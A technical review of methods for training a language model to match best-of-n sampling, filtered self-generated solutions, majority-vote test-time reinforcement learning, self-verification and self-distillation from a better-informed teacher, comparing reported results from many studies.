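A large n magnifies errors in F. With n = 100, an answer at the 99th percentile has 2.7 times the factor of one at the 98th, and the two are hard to distinguish using a few hundred samples. Amini and colleagues checked their estimates on 5,000 prompts and found no statistically significant difference between using 250 and 600 samples on any of them. This is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate enough for large n, because the test covered the whole distribution, while a large n depends on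 its extreme top end. A more direct check at n = 10 was encouraging. A student trained with only 32 stored samples per prompt earned rewards competitive with those from larger batches, and preparing the samples took ten minutes on one graphics processor.

BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, avoids estimating F altogether. They draw eight answers per prompt from the original model and keep the best and the worst. One part of the training loss is ordinary fine-tuning on the best answer, which minimises the forward divergence. The other part compares the two answers. Under the best-of-n distribution, the log-probability of the best answer rises relative to that of the worst by an average of

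(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

which is about 18.1 nats for n = 8. The second part penalises the squared difference between the student's relative change and this number. It pushes every pair towards the same gap, although the true gap varies from pair to pair. Used alone, it also has a loophole, since the student can make both answers less likely as long as the worst one falls further. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long answers, and they included the fine-tuning part to prevent this.

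### Repeating best-of-2

Matching best-of-16 directly requires either drawing sixteen samples for every training example or estimating F precisely. BOND can instead distill best-of-2 repeatedly. The winner of best-of-2 scores no higher than y only if both samples do, which has probability F(y)². If a student reproduces that distribution exactly, two samples from the student both score no higher than y with probability F(y)² × F(y)² = F(y)⁴, the same as for four samples from the original model. Distilling best-of-2 twice therefore targets best-of-4, and ten rounds target best-of-1,024, although no round draws more than two samples at a time for selection.

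Any shortfall compounds in the same way. The formula also works for fractional n, so if each round were equivalent to only best-of-1.8, ten rounds would give best-of-357.

The practical version, J-BOND, compares the student with an *anchor*, a slowly moving copy of itself. For each prompt, the anchor writes two answers and the student writes one. J-BOND fine-tunes the student on the better of the anchor's answers. The student's own answer earns a reward of −ln 16 if it scores below both of the anchor's answers, and zero otherwise. This reward is a crude estimate of ln F, but its average is exact for a median answer, which scores below both anchor answers with probability 1/4 and so has an expected reward of −(ln 16)/4 = ln 0.5. After each step, J-BOND moves the anchor's weights a small part of the way towards the student's (2% in the main comparison).

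The developer does not need to choose n in advance but must decide when to stop, because the effective n keeps growing. Experiments by Gao and colleagues showed that a large n can favor outputs that the scorer mistakenly rates highly.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Sessa and colleagues first tested BOND on summaries of news articles, starting from a T5 model. With n = 8, training on an even mixture of the two divergences brought the student closer to the best-of-8 distribution by both measures, while training on one alone did less to reduce the other. Fine-tuning only on the winning samples also produced lower-ranked answers. When they fixed n at 4, 8 or 16, scores levelled off, earliest for the smallest n. The iterated versions, with n = 2 or 4 per round, kept improving with about the same divergence from the starting model.

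On Gemma 7B, J-BOND gave a higher reward for the same divergence than ordinary reinforcement learning did with any of four drift penalties between 0.001 and 1. The ordinary method's results depended heavily on the penalty. Google used J-BOND to train several released models, including the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 1.1.

Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the scorer. They trained about 32 models per method with different settings, then identified the models that no other trained model beat on both win rate and divergence. Of these, 50% came from their own method, 42% from DPO (direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers), 4% from ordinary reinforcement learning and 4% from BoNBoN. Best-of-n sampling itself did better than any of the trained models.

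In the second test, Pythia-2.8B summarized Reddit posts, with n = 100 and 200 samples per prompt to estimate F. A larger reward model that was not used in training scored the summaries. The student clearly outscored ordinary reinforcement learning at low sampling temperatures, but by win rate the two were about equal at higher ones. For one post, at a temperature of 0.5, the original model's summary scored 3.08, the student's 6.79 and the best-of-100 winner 9.18, so the student kept 61% of the gain. At a temperature of 0.25, the student's summary of the same post scored higher than the best-of-100 winner, 7.39 against 7.14. Scores for single summaries depend too much on chance to establish how much of the gain the student keeps.

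Gui and colleagues also used Pythia-2.8B, with 106,754 training dialogues and a separate set of Reddit summaries. They used an existing reward model both to pick the training answers and to judge the results. On dialogue, one BoNBoN model won about 85% of comparisons with the original model, where real best-of-8 should win 89%. That is about 90% of best-of-8's gain over the 50% an unchanged model would score. This percentage makes the match look closer than it is, because win rates differ less as n rises, and best-of-6 would already win 86%. Rival methods with similar win rates sometimes nearly doubled the length of the answers, and the estimated KL divergence did not capture this change.

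Each group found that its own method was the best of those it trained, and the two groups that tested BoNBoN disagree about how good it is. All three groups got weak results from plain fine-tuning on the winners, even though in theory it aims at exactly the right distribution. Sessa and colleagues found that it lagged behind other methods, Amini and colleagues found that it gave poor trade-offs, and it produced only marginal improvement for Gui and colleagues, who attribute this to inefficient use of data. Fine-tuning learns only from examples of good answers, while the other methods also learn from how answers compare. The models are all small and old by current standards, and most of the comparisons used reward-model scores, so the results are weak evidence about how much problem-solving ability the training preserves.

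### Later work

Some later methods change the target distribution. *Faster WIND* (2024) treats repeated best-of-n distillation as solving a game over win rates and derives a faster algorithm for it. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a temperature to the selection step, which lets a developer move smoothly between the original distribution and one that always favours the highest score. For developers who keep using best-of-n, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates from logged answers how well different values of n would perform. One of its rules chooses n using a cautious estimate of the improvement over the original model, to avoid values that make the answers worse.

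*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes an alternative to distillation that keeps using best-of-n and trains the model to produce good candidates for it. As n grows, the model learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones, because only one answer in each batch has to succeed. Distillation towards best-of-n instead aims to make each individual sample good.

*GoldenStart* (2026) applies the same idea to models that generate actions instead of text. These models start from random noise. Best-of-n selection finds noise samples that lead to high-value actions, and a second network learns to produce similar samples directly.

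### Best-of-n and keeping only the answers that pass

The formulas above assume that every answer has a different score. A program that checks mathematics problems gives only two scores, pass and fail, so best-of-n picks at random among the answers that pass, or among all n answers if none pass. On the earlier problem with p = 0.2, four samples include a correct answer 59% of the time. In the other 41% of cases, best-of-4 returns a wrong answer.

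A *filter* keeps only the answers that pass. If all four fail, the training file has no example from that attempt. The answers it keeps follow the model's distribution conditioned on success, which is π(y)/p for correct answers and zero for wrong ones.

| Target for a problem with p = 0.2 | Factor for each correct answer | Factor for each wrong answer | Success rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
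| Original model | 1 | 1 | 20% | 0 |
| Best-of-4 | 2.95 | 0.51 | 59% | 0.36 |
| Filter | 5 | 0 | 100% | 1.61 |

A student that matched best-of-4 exactly would solve this problem 59% of the time, and one that matched the filter would always solve it, but neither figure predicts its success on new problems. Drawing sixteen samples instead of four raises the best-of-n target from 59% to 97%. The filter's target stays at 100%, and the extra samples only make the problem more likely to contribute at least one example.

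Beirami and colleagues analyse a version of the filter that keeps sampling until an answer reaches a set score. In this example it needs five draws on average, and its divergence from the original model is ln(1/p). They find that it raises the reward more for the same amount of compute, while best-of-n achieves a higher win rate for the same divergence. Best-of-n has that advantage only when scores are graded. With a pass/fail checker, its distribution approaches the filter's as n grows.

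A filter suits tasks with a reliable standard of correctness, because it keeps wrong answers out of the training data. Best-of-n suits tasks such as summarising, where the scorer can rank answers but there is no natural pass mark. A developer can also combine the two methods. In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026), a best-of-100 search simulates the start of each candidate action, discards the candidates that fail and ranks the rest by expected reward. If every candidate fails, the whole attempt counts as a failure. The action-generating model then trains on the demonstrations the search produced.

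## Training on the answers that were kept

The first mathematics example used the simplest recipe for distilling repeated sampling, which is to sample answers, filter them, and fine-tune on those that pass. The developer can repeat these steps, using the new model to generate the next round of answers but usually starting each fine-tuning from the original weights. Versions of this recipe differ mainly in the filter, which can use known answers, agreement among the samples, or the model's own judgement. One version has no filter.

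### Known answers

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the recipe to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The training questions came with answers, but only a few examples had worked solutions. GPT-J wrote one solution per question, and the researchers trained it on those that ended in the right answer. After several rounds of this, its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a five-option multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose from 36.6% to 68.8%. Training GPT-J on the answers to all the questions, without any reasoning, gave 60.0%.

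The loop stalls once the model stops solving new training questions. To get past this, Zelikman and colleagues showed GPT-J the correct answer to each question it had failed, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the answer from the prompt before training. This *rationalisation* raised CommonsenseQA accuracy to 72.5% but made little difference on school mathematics (10.7% with it, 10.1% without).

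Rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws many solutions per question instead of one. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, drew 100 per question from LLaMA models already fine-tuned on human solutions to GSM8K. They discarded solutions with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic, then kept one solution for each distinct ordered list of equations. Adding these to the human solutions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7% and the 13-billion model's from 43.0% to 49.1%. The 33-billion model did not improve. On average, 89 of its 100 solutions were correct, but they contained fewer than three distinct lists of equations per question, compared with more than five for the smaller models. Pooling solutions from several models raised the 7-billion model's accuracy to 49.3%, which suggests that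 variety matters more than the number of correct solutions.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) described the loop as a case of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method, and called their version ReST-EM. For each problem, the expectation step sets the filter's distribution described earlier as the target, and the maximisation step fine-tunes the model towards it. If both steps were exact, repeating them would never reduce a lower bound on the log-probability of success. This guarantee covers only the training problems, and in practice the steps are inexact because training uses a limited number of samples.

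Singh and colleagues sampled solutions from Google's PaLM 2 models, 32 for each problem in MATH and 64 for each in APPS, a set of programming problems. Training on the solutions that were kept raised accuracy on new MATH problems by 5.9 points for a smaller model and 6.3 for the largest, and on APPS by 5.6 and 6.4. The model's own solutions made better training data than human ones, even when the researchers compared one solution of each kind for the same roughly 5,000 questions. The researchers suggest that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself.

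### Agreement among samples

When the correct answers are unknown, a majority vote over the model's own answers can be used instead. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which introduced voting over sampled reasoning, proposed fine-tuning on the results so that the model would need to generate only one answer. Huang, Gu and colleagues tried this in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They sampled 32 solutions per question and trained on all those that reached the most common answer. With voting used both before and after training, accuracy rose from 74.4% to 82.1% on GSM8K and from 78.2% to 83.0% on DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic. A single answer from the trained model nearly matched or beat the untrained model's vote.

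Voted answers were more often right when more samples agreed on them, so questions with wrong voted answers tended to contribute fewer solutions to the training file.

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses the vote as a reward. *TTVS* (2026) writes the reward as 1 if a sample's answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the losing answers less likely, whereas fine-tuning would leave them out. Developers normally apply TTRL to the unlabelled test questions. *TTRL* (2025) reports that the trained model can exceed the accuracy of the original model's vote. This is possible because the model votes again after each update, and what it learns from correctly labelled questions can change its vote on others.

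Training can reinforce a wrong answer when it is the one the model gives most often. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, divide the error into a bias that would remain with unlimited samples and random variation from drawing only a few. The bias comes from questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong. They note that this bias generally cannot be detected without outside information, so their method targets the variation by making more cautious updates where the vote is unreliable. It equalled or beat the strongest earlier version of TTRL in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when the consensus is strong, and adds negative labels to rule out other answers. *MS-TTRL* (2026) points out that most such methods still rely on how often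 an answer appears.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing training solutions while keeping the rest of the recipe fixed. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds of 256 questions and tested it on 60 AIME problems, where its initial accuracy was about 18% per sample. Filtering by known answers raised accuracy by 1.8 points. Filtering by vote changed it by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points in three runs that differed only in their random seed. Training on solutions from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, raised it by 13 to 16 points. In training this short, the random seed affected accuracy more than the choice between voting and known answers, and both effects were much smaller than the gain from a stronger teacher.

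A TTRL-style version collapsed into endless repetition in all three runs. In one run, the accuracy of the vote on the training questions rose from 77.9% to 85.1% after an update had already damaged the model, so a developer watching only the vote would have missed the problem.

### The model's own checks

A model can also inspect the whole solution instead of counting final answers. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, used this approach on Qwen3 models that had already been through extensive training in reasoning. They took about 53,000 mathematics questions, 26,000 science questions and 9,000 programming questions from the OpenThoughts collection and threw away the answers. The model wrote n solutions per question and put each one through three checks:

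- **Cycle consistency.** The model sees only the solution and guesses what the question was. A second call compares the guess with the real question.
- **Factual errors.** The model looks for false claims, miscalculations and faulty logic.
- **Total correctness.** The model works out its own solution for comparison and rejects anything partial, vague or wrong.

The model repeats each check v times, and a solution must pass every time. For each question, Lee and Liang trained on the first solution that passed.

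With v = 5, a solution receives fifteen verdicts. If a good solution passes each one 90% of the time, independently, it passes all fifteen only 21% of the time. With eight good solutions, the chance that at least one passes all fifteen is 84%. A bad solution that passes each verdict half the time would pass all fifteen about once in 33,000 attempts. But if it contains a mistake that the model consistently overlooks, repeating the checks does not help.

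Lee and Liang varied n and v for the 4-billion-parameter model. The table shows the change in percentage points on two tests each in mathematics (the AIME and HMMT competitions), science (GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE) and programming (two sets of problems from LiveCodeBench, or LCB).

| n | v | AIME 2026 | HMMT | GPQA | HLE | LCB v5 | LCB v6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
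| No filter | – | +3.0 | +1.7 | +5.3 | +1.2 | −2.1 | −1.1 | +1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | +4.4 | +2.0 | +4.3 | +3.1 | +1.3 | +1.9 | +2.8 |
| 1 | 3 | +4.4 | +2.7 | +6.1 | +1.5 | +4.2 | +3.9 | +3.8 |
| 1 | 5 | +1.0 | +2.0 | +4.3 | +0.9 | +3.8 | +4.1 | +2.7 |
| 4 | 1 | +4.4 | +2.0 | +3.9 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.3 | +1.4 |
| 4 | 3 | +4.7 | +4.0 | +6.9 | +6.2 | +2.0 | 0.0 | +4.0 |
| 4 | 5 | +4.7 | +2.7 | +3.9 | +1.8 | +2.3 | +2.2 | +2.9 |
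| 8 | 1 | +1.7 | +5.4 | +3.7 | +1.6 | +1.1 | +1.7 | +2.5 |
| 8 | 3 | +1.7 | +6.4 | +3.1 | +2.4 | +0.4 | +6.7 | +3.5 |
| 8 | 5 | +10.0 | +6.7 | +9.6 | +1.5 | +3.9 | +4.4 | +6.0 |

The setting that used the most compute did best overall, but the pattern is uneven. On AIME, with eight samples, the gain stayed at 1.7 points as v went from 1 to 3 and then jumped to 10.0. AIME 2026 has only 30 problems, and with ten attempts at each, the standard error of a score can be nearly three points. Drawing more samples hardly helped except in the last row, possibly because extra samples matter only for questions where the first solution failed. Those questions tend to be harder, and a solution that passes on them is more likely to be wrong.

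The abstract gives the 4-billion-parameter model's improvement in mathematics as 16.7 points. This is the sum of the gains on AIME (10.0) and HMMT (6.7), which average 8.4. The abstract's figures for science and coding are also sums.

Replacing the three checks with one simple question about correctness, also asked five times, reduced the gains to 5.4 points on AIME and 4.4 on HMMT. The three checks had an advantage in this comparison because they produced fifteen verdicts instead of five.

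The results by model size, with n = 8 and v = 5, were as follows.

| Model | AIME 2026 | HMMT | GPQA | HLE | LCB v5 | LCB v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.7 → 12.7 | 6.7 → 10.0 | 16.7 → 26.4 | 12.3 → 11.4 | 9.0 → 11.3 | 10.1 → 11.9 |
| 4B | 59.3 → 69.3 | 39.3 → 46.0 | 50.8 → 60.4 | 8.5 → 10.0 | 45.1 → 49.0 | 37.5 → 41.9 |
| 8B | 62.0 → 64.7 | 42.3 → 48.7 | 61.1 → 63.1 | 8.7 → 12.0 | 38.6 → 42.8 | 32.4 → 38.2 |

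Some of these gains may not reflect better reasoning. GPQA questions have four options, so the smallest model only rose from well below chance to about chance. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored lower in programming than the 4-billion one, which is odd for models of the same family. Both results suggest that some answers failed because they were unfinished or in the wrong format. Training could fix that, since Lee and Liang discarded malformed solutions before any other check. They did this even for the "no filter" data, which may be why those data helped in mathematics and science.

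Lee and Liang also tried running the same checks on each test question without training the model. This takes up to 168 calls per question (eight to write solutions and 160 to check them), compared with one call for the trained model.

| Model | AIME 2026, checks at answer time | AIME 2026, trained | HMMT, checks at answer time | HMMT, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 10.7 | 12.7 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
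| 4B | 68.0 | 69.3 | 45.3 | 46.0 |
| 8B | 67.7 | 64.7 | 47.0 | 48.7 |

The trained model scored higher in five of the six comparisons, but by two points at most, so the two approaches are best treated as equally accurate. One answer from the trained model can match a search over eight answers from the untrained model because training draws on thousands of other questions, while the search can only choose among the eight answers to the current question.

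### No filter at all

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) improved six models by training them on their own unchecked programs. This is surprising because a model that learned to reproduce its own ordinary samples perfectly would not change. They drew one program for each of about 10,000 contest problems and removed only empty answers and one-line stubs. On LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4% to 55.3%, and the other five models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points. The share of problems solved by at least one of five samples also rose for all six.

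To generate the samples for Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the researchers raised the temperature to 1.6 and allowed only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, then only the smallest group of those with a combined probability of at least 80%. Training on these samples teaches the model to avoid the unlikely tokens that this truncation removed.

Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", such as the value after `if n ==`, only one token is right. At a "fork", such as the start of a function, several approaches could work. A low temperature reduces errors at locks but also reduces variety at forks, and a high temperature increases both. Training on truncated samples reduces errors at locks while leaving several options at forks. Small reductions in error at each lock add up over a whole program. A program with 100 locks and a 1% chance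 of error at each is free of such errors 37% of the time, but with a 0.2% chance it is free of them 82% of the time.

Two of their experiments support this account. In the first, changing the temperature of the untrained 30-billion-parameter model moved its score only between 41.3% and 43.5%, so better sampling settings alone could not produce the gain. In the second, they trained the model on samples drawn at a temperature of 2.0 without truncation. The model improved to 48.1% even though about 62% of these samples contained no usable code and many turned into gibberish, so correct programs could hardly have been the main source of that gain.

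The method can damage other skills, especially in smaller models. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on a shell programming test. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on AIME 2024, often because it wrote code instead of giving a number.

### Why unfiltered training helped in one study and hurt in the other

Training on unfiltered data lowered coding scores in Lee and Liang's study but raised them in Zhang and colleagues' study. The studies used models of the same size but differed in most other respects.

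| | Zhang and colleagues, Instruct | Zhang and colleagues, Thinking | Lee and Liang, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | Qwen3-4B |
| Sampling temperature | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Truncation | top 20 tokens, 80% | top 20 tokens, 95% | 95% |
| Peak learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000005 | 0.00002 |
| Examples processed | 80,000 | 9,600 | up to 256,000 |
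| Change on LCB v6 | +7.5 | +3.3 | −1.1 |

The sampling settings are one likely cause. Zhang and colleagues found that, without truncation, performance depended largely on the training temperature multiplied by the temperature used after training, and was best when this product was near 1.2. Runs without truncation also beat the untrained model over a narrower range of temperatures. Lee and Liang's settings, a low temperature with light truncation, may fall outside that range. But temperature can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.5 points after training on samples drawn at 0.8, though with stronger truncation.

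The amount of training may matter as much. If Lee and Liang's file held one program per question, their full schedule went through it about 28 times, compared with eight times for the Instruct model and once for the Thinking model. Their learning rate was also four times as high. Training on wrong programs that many times could teach the model specific mistakes, while a lighter schedule might change only its general habits.

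The harm itself is also uncertain. Scores dropped by one or two points, about as much as the unexplained variation between other rows of the ablation, although they also fell on a third coding test, which Lee and Liang used for validation. *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus* (2026) provides some evidence of harm. It reports that two older models, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, got worse after training on self-generated code for all problems.

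The results are therefore compatible. Training on unchecked code can help when the sampling settings improve the model's choice of tokens, but we shouldn't expect it to help under ordinary settings. One could test this directly by training two copies of the same model, one on code sampled with each set of settings, using the same questions and number of training steps.

### Easy problems, unsolved problems and lucky answers

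Keeping every correct answer fills the training file with easy problems. With 32 samples, a problem the model solves 90% of the time contributes about 29 solutions on average, and one it solves 2% of the time contributes 0.64, a ratio of 45 to 1. Singh and colleagues limited each problem to ten solutions, which would reduce the ratio to about 16 to 1. Keeping one solution per problem reduces it to about 2 to 1, since the hard problem yields at least one correct solution 48% of the time. When Lee and Liang trained on every solution that passed instead of only the first for each problem, the average gain on their two mathematics tests fell from 8.4 points to 4.9.

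Problems that the model never solves contribute nothing to the training data. Training on easier problems can eventually help the model solve them, as when GPT-J learned to add longer numbers only after it had mastered shorter ones. Giving the model hints is more direct, but Singh and colleagues found in early tests that hints produced many more solutions with a correct answer and faulty reasoning. Xu and colleagues looked at 22 AIME problems that Qwen3-8B solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Training on its own solutions clearly improved its performance on no more than two of them in any run, while training on the larger model's solutions improved it on between eight and eleven.

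Checking the final answer also lets through solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and this happens more often when the answer is easy to guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly to the right answer 10% of the time and otherwise guesses. On a test with five options, 18% of its solutions are lucky guesses, so 64% of those that pass contain bad reasoning. On AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, bad reasoning appears in under 1% of the solutions that pass. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at higher temperatures made such solutions more common, and that training on them stopped the model from generalising.

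Drawing more samples doesn't make up for a loose filter. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), a model trained on those of its own programs that passed a check, which involved running them. Sampling eight programs per task with a strict version of the check gave better results than sampling 32 with a looser one.

Even with a reliable filter, training can make a model worse at problems it could already solve. In one of Xu and colleagues' runs, training on answers filtered against known answers raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy by 5.6 points on 1,163 MATH problems of intermediate difficulty. But 106 problems that the model had solved at least half the time no longer met the researchers' standard for a solved problem, compared with about eight when they retested a model without training it. On 58 of the 106, the success rate fell by more than 23 points, a larger change than any they saw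 without training.

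## Refining an answer and training the revision into the model

Refinement has the model revise its failed attempts instead of discarding them, as filtering does. Several methods from 2026 train the gains from refinement into the model without a finished revision of each answer. They compare the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its own answer with and without some extra information, and train it towards the probabilities it gives with that information.

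### Revising an answer and starting again

Resampling draws every answer to a question x from the same distribution, π(y | x). In refinement, the distribution also depends on what the model wrote before. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) defines attempt k as a draw from π(yₖ | x, yₖ₋₁) or, when a test is available, from π(yₖ | x, yₖ₋₁, the test result for yₖ₋₁). The last attempt becomes the answer unless there is a test, in which case any attempt that passes can be used.

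The attempts are no longer independent, so the pass@k formula does not apply. This dependence can help or hurt. An error message can rule out an approach that a fresh sample might repeat, but an earlier attempt in the prompt makes a similar one more likely. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models with up to eight earlier solutions in the prompt wrote fewer than 2,000 tokens of reasoning on average and sometimes copied a solution word for word. On one programming problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same program as its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts, although the prompt included the error from the test it kept failing.

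A little arithmetic shows when revision helps. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. Accuracy after revision is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)r

Suppose a model answers 80% of problems correctly, and revision fixes 10% of its wrong answers but breaks 2% of its correct ones. Revision then adds 2.0 points and loses 1.6, so accuracy rises to 80.4%. If the model starts at 90% instead, the same rates lower its accuracy to 89.2%. A reliable test prevents these losses because the developer can revise only the answers that fail. In that case, revision beats resampling if it is more likely than a fresh sample to solve the failed problems.

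### When revision beats a fresh sample

*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2024, including *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, in which models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. In newer experiments, whether self-correction helps depends on the conditions.

Bilal and colleagues' method, ARR, starts with four samples and revises each with a fixed prompt, always taking the most probable token. If a revision reproduces its input, another pass would do the same, so ARR keeps that answer as a vote and uses the remaining compute for a new sample. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, ARR matched ordinary majority voting at equal compute on three of five mathematics tests, including MATH500, where it scored 84.6%. Voting was better on the other two, by up to 7.3 points. Revision raised the accuracy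 of individual solutions by at most 2.5 points, and about half of the first revisions changed nothing. Without new samples to replace finished solutions, ARR's MATH500 score fell to 81.5%.

Bilal and colleagues define *net repair* as the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers spoiled, divided by the number of revisions. Across models and tests, its correlation with ARR's advantage over voting was 0.76. Where net repair exceeded 0.25%, ARR was 1.3 points better on average, and where it was negative, voting was 8.7 points better. On the logic puzzles in the LiveBench benchmark, voting beat ARR for all five models tested, by up to 20.4 points. ARR's lead of 7 to 14.5 points in two tests of a Gemma model had little to do with reasoning, because it came from answers that lacked the required format until the model revised them.

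Feedback from a checker modestly improves a model's chance of solving a problem. In *ReAPO* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base made a second attempt at AIME 2025 problems after a checker reported that the first had failed. This matched the coverage of 2,048 independent samples with about 1.7 times fewer answers, but showed no clear advantage at small budgets. Some of the gain could come from guessing, since random guesses would solve 87% of AIME problems within 2,048 attempts, and at this scale a retry has some advantage merely from not repeating a wrong answer.

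*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) compared fresh samples with revision on LiveCodeBench programming problems that Qwen3-8B rarely solved. The revising model saw error messages and failed tests from its earlier attempts. After 2,750 attempts per problem, fresh sampling had found a solution in 41.5% of cases on the nine hardest problems, and revision in 35.6%. On a wider set of 19 hard problems, including these nine, the figures were 72.3% and 68.4%. Revision worked better when the prompt kept the past feedback but left out the past programs, which fits the evidence about copying. After roughly 800 to 1,000 attempts, the revision prompt was full and the oldest feedback had to be removed.

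### A teacher with more information

One way to train revision into a model is to collect the revised answers that pass a test and fine-tune on them, as with any other filtered samples. *Self-distillation from a better-informed copy* skips the revised answer:

1. The student writes an answer y to the question x.
2. A copy of the same model, the teacher, receives the question and some extra information c, such as an error message or a solution. It then reads the student's answer and gives a probability for every possible next token at each position. It writes nothing.
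3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Let hₜ be the part of the student's answer before position t. Write S for the student's probabilities and T for the teacher's. The loss is

L = average over the student's answers of Σₜ D( S(· | x, hₜ) ‖ T(· | x, c, hₜ) )

where D is the KL divergence or a relative of it. This is on-policy distillation, with extra information taking the place of a larger teacher. Because the teacher only reads, it can process a whole answer in one pass, which is much faster than writing a new one.

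Training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore c. Accuracy also depends on how fast the teacher's weights change. When Hübotter and colleagues updated the teacher at every step along with the student, training eventually broke down, and the best accuracy was 36.1%. A teacher frozen at the start gave 48.8%, and one that changed slowly gave up to 50.6%.

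### One wrong step through the loss

Hübotter and colleagues illustrate the method with a request for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B wrote `range(1, n + 1)`, which includes n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The mistake comes after `range(1, n`, where the model wrote a plus sign instead of a closing bracket. Suppose that only these two tokens are possible, with probabilities invented for illustration.

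| Next token | Student | Teacher | ln(teacher/student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+` (the token written) | 0.90 | 0.20 | −1.50 |
| `)` | 0.10 | 0.80 | +2.08 |

The divergence at this position is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.354 − 0.208 = 1.146 nats

The feedback makes no difference at the word `def`, so the student and teacher give almost the same probabilities there and the divergence is near zero. The loss therefore concentrates on the step that contains the error.

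To reduce it, training adjusts the scores from which the student computes its probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is S · (ln(S/T) − D), which is +0.32 for the plus sign and −0.32 for the bracket. A step of size 1 against the slope would cut the probability of the plus sign from 90% to 83% and the divergence from 1.15 to 0.90. (Real training takes much smaller steps and changes weights that affect other answers too.)

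By contrast, the simplest form of GRPO, a widely used algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, gives every token in an answer the same credit. That credit is the answer's reward minus the average reward of the batch. If one of four programs passes, every token of a failing program gets −0.25, including `def`. If all four fail, every token gets zero, which provides no training signal, whereas the better-informed teacher still provides one if the feedback is informative.

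Training also carries a risk because it passes on whatever the extra information contains, whether or not it applies to the next question. In the example, the original request never ruled out n, so the student would learn to leave it out when nobody has asked for that.

### Error messages, reference solutions and a single verdict

Hübotter and colleagues call their version SDPO. Two others are OPSD, from *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), and SD-Zero, from *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026). The versions differ mainly in what the teacher sees besides the question. The scores below are average accuracies in percent.

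| Method | Extra information for the teacher | Model and test | Before | After | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | Error messages, or one of the student's own correct answers, or both | Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench v6 | 27.9 | 48.8 | 41.2 |
| OPSD | A reference solution | Qwen3-1.7B, three mathematics competitions | 37.1 | 42.5 | 37.7 |
| OPSD | A reference solution | Qwen3-8B, same tests | 61.8 | 63.4 | 64.0 |
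| SD-Zero | The student's attempt and whether it was right | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, eight tests | 49.8 | 60.3 | 53.1 |
| SD-Zero | The student's attempt and whether it was right | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, same tests | 41.1 | 51.5 | 44.8 |

The rows come from different evaluations, so they do not rank the three methods. In the SDPO row, training and grading used the same 131 problems, and a random half of the tests were available during training. That result shows how quickly the model masters a fixed set of problems, but is weaker evidence of how it would do on new ones. Hübotter and colleagues did hold out test questions for science and tool use, where SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%. The only extra information in those experiments was a correct answer from the same batch.

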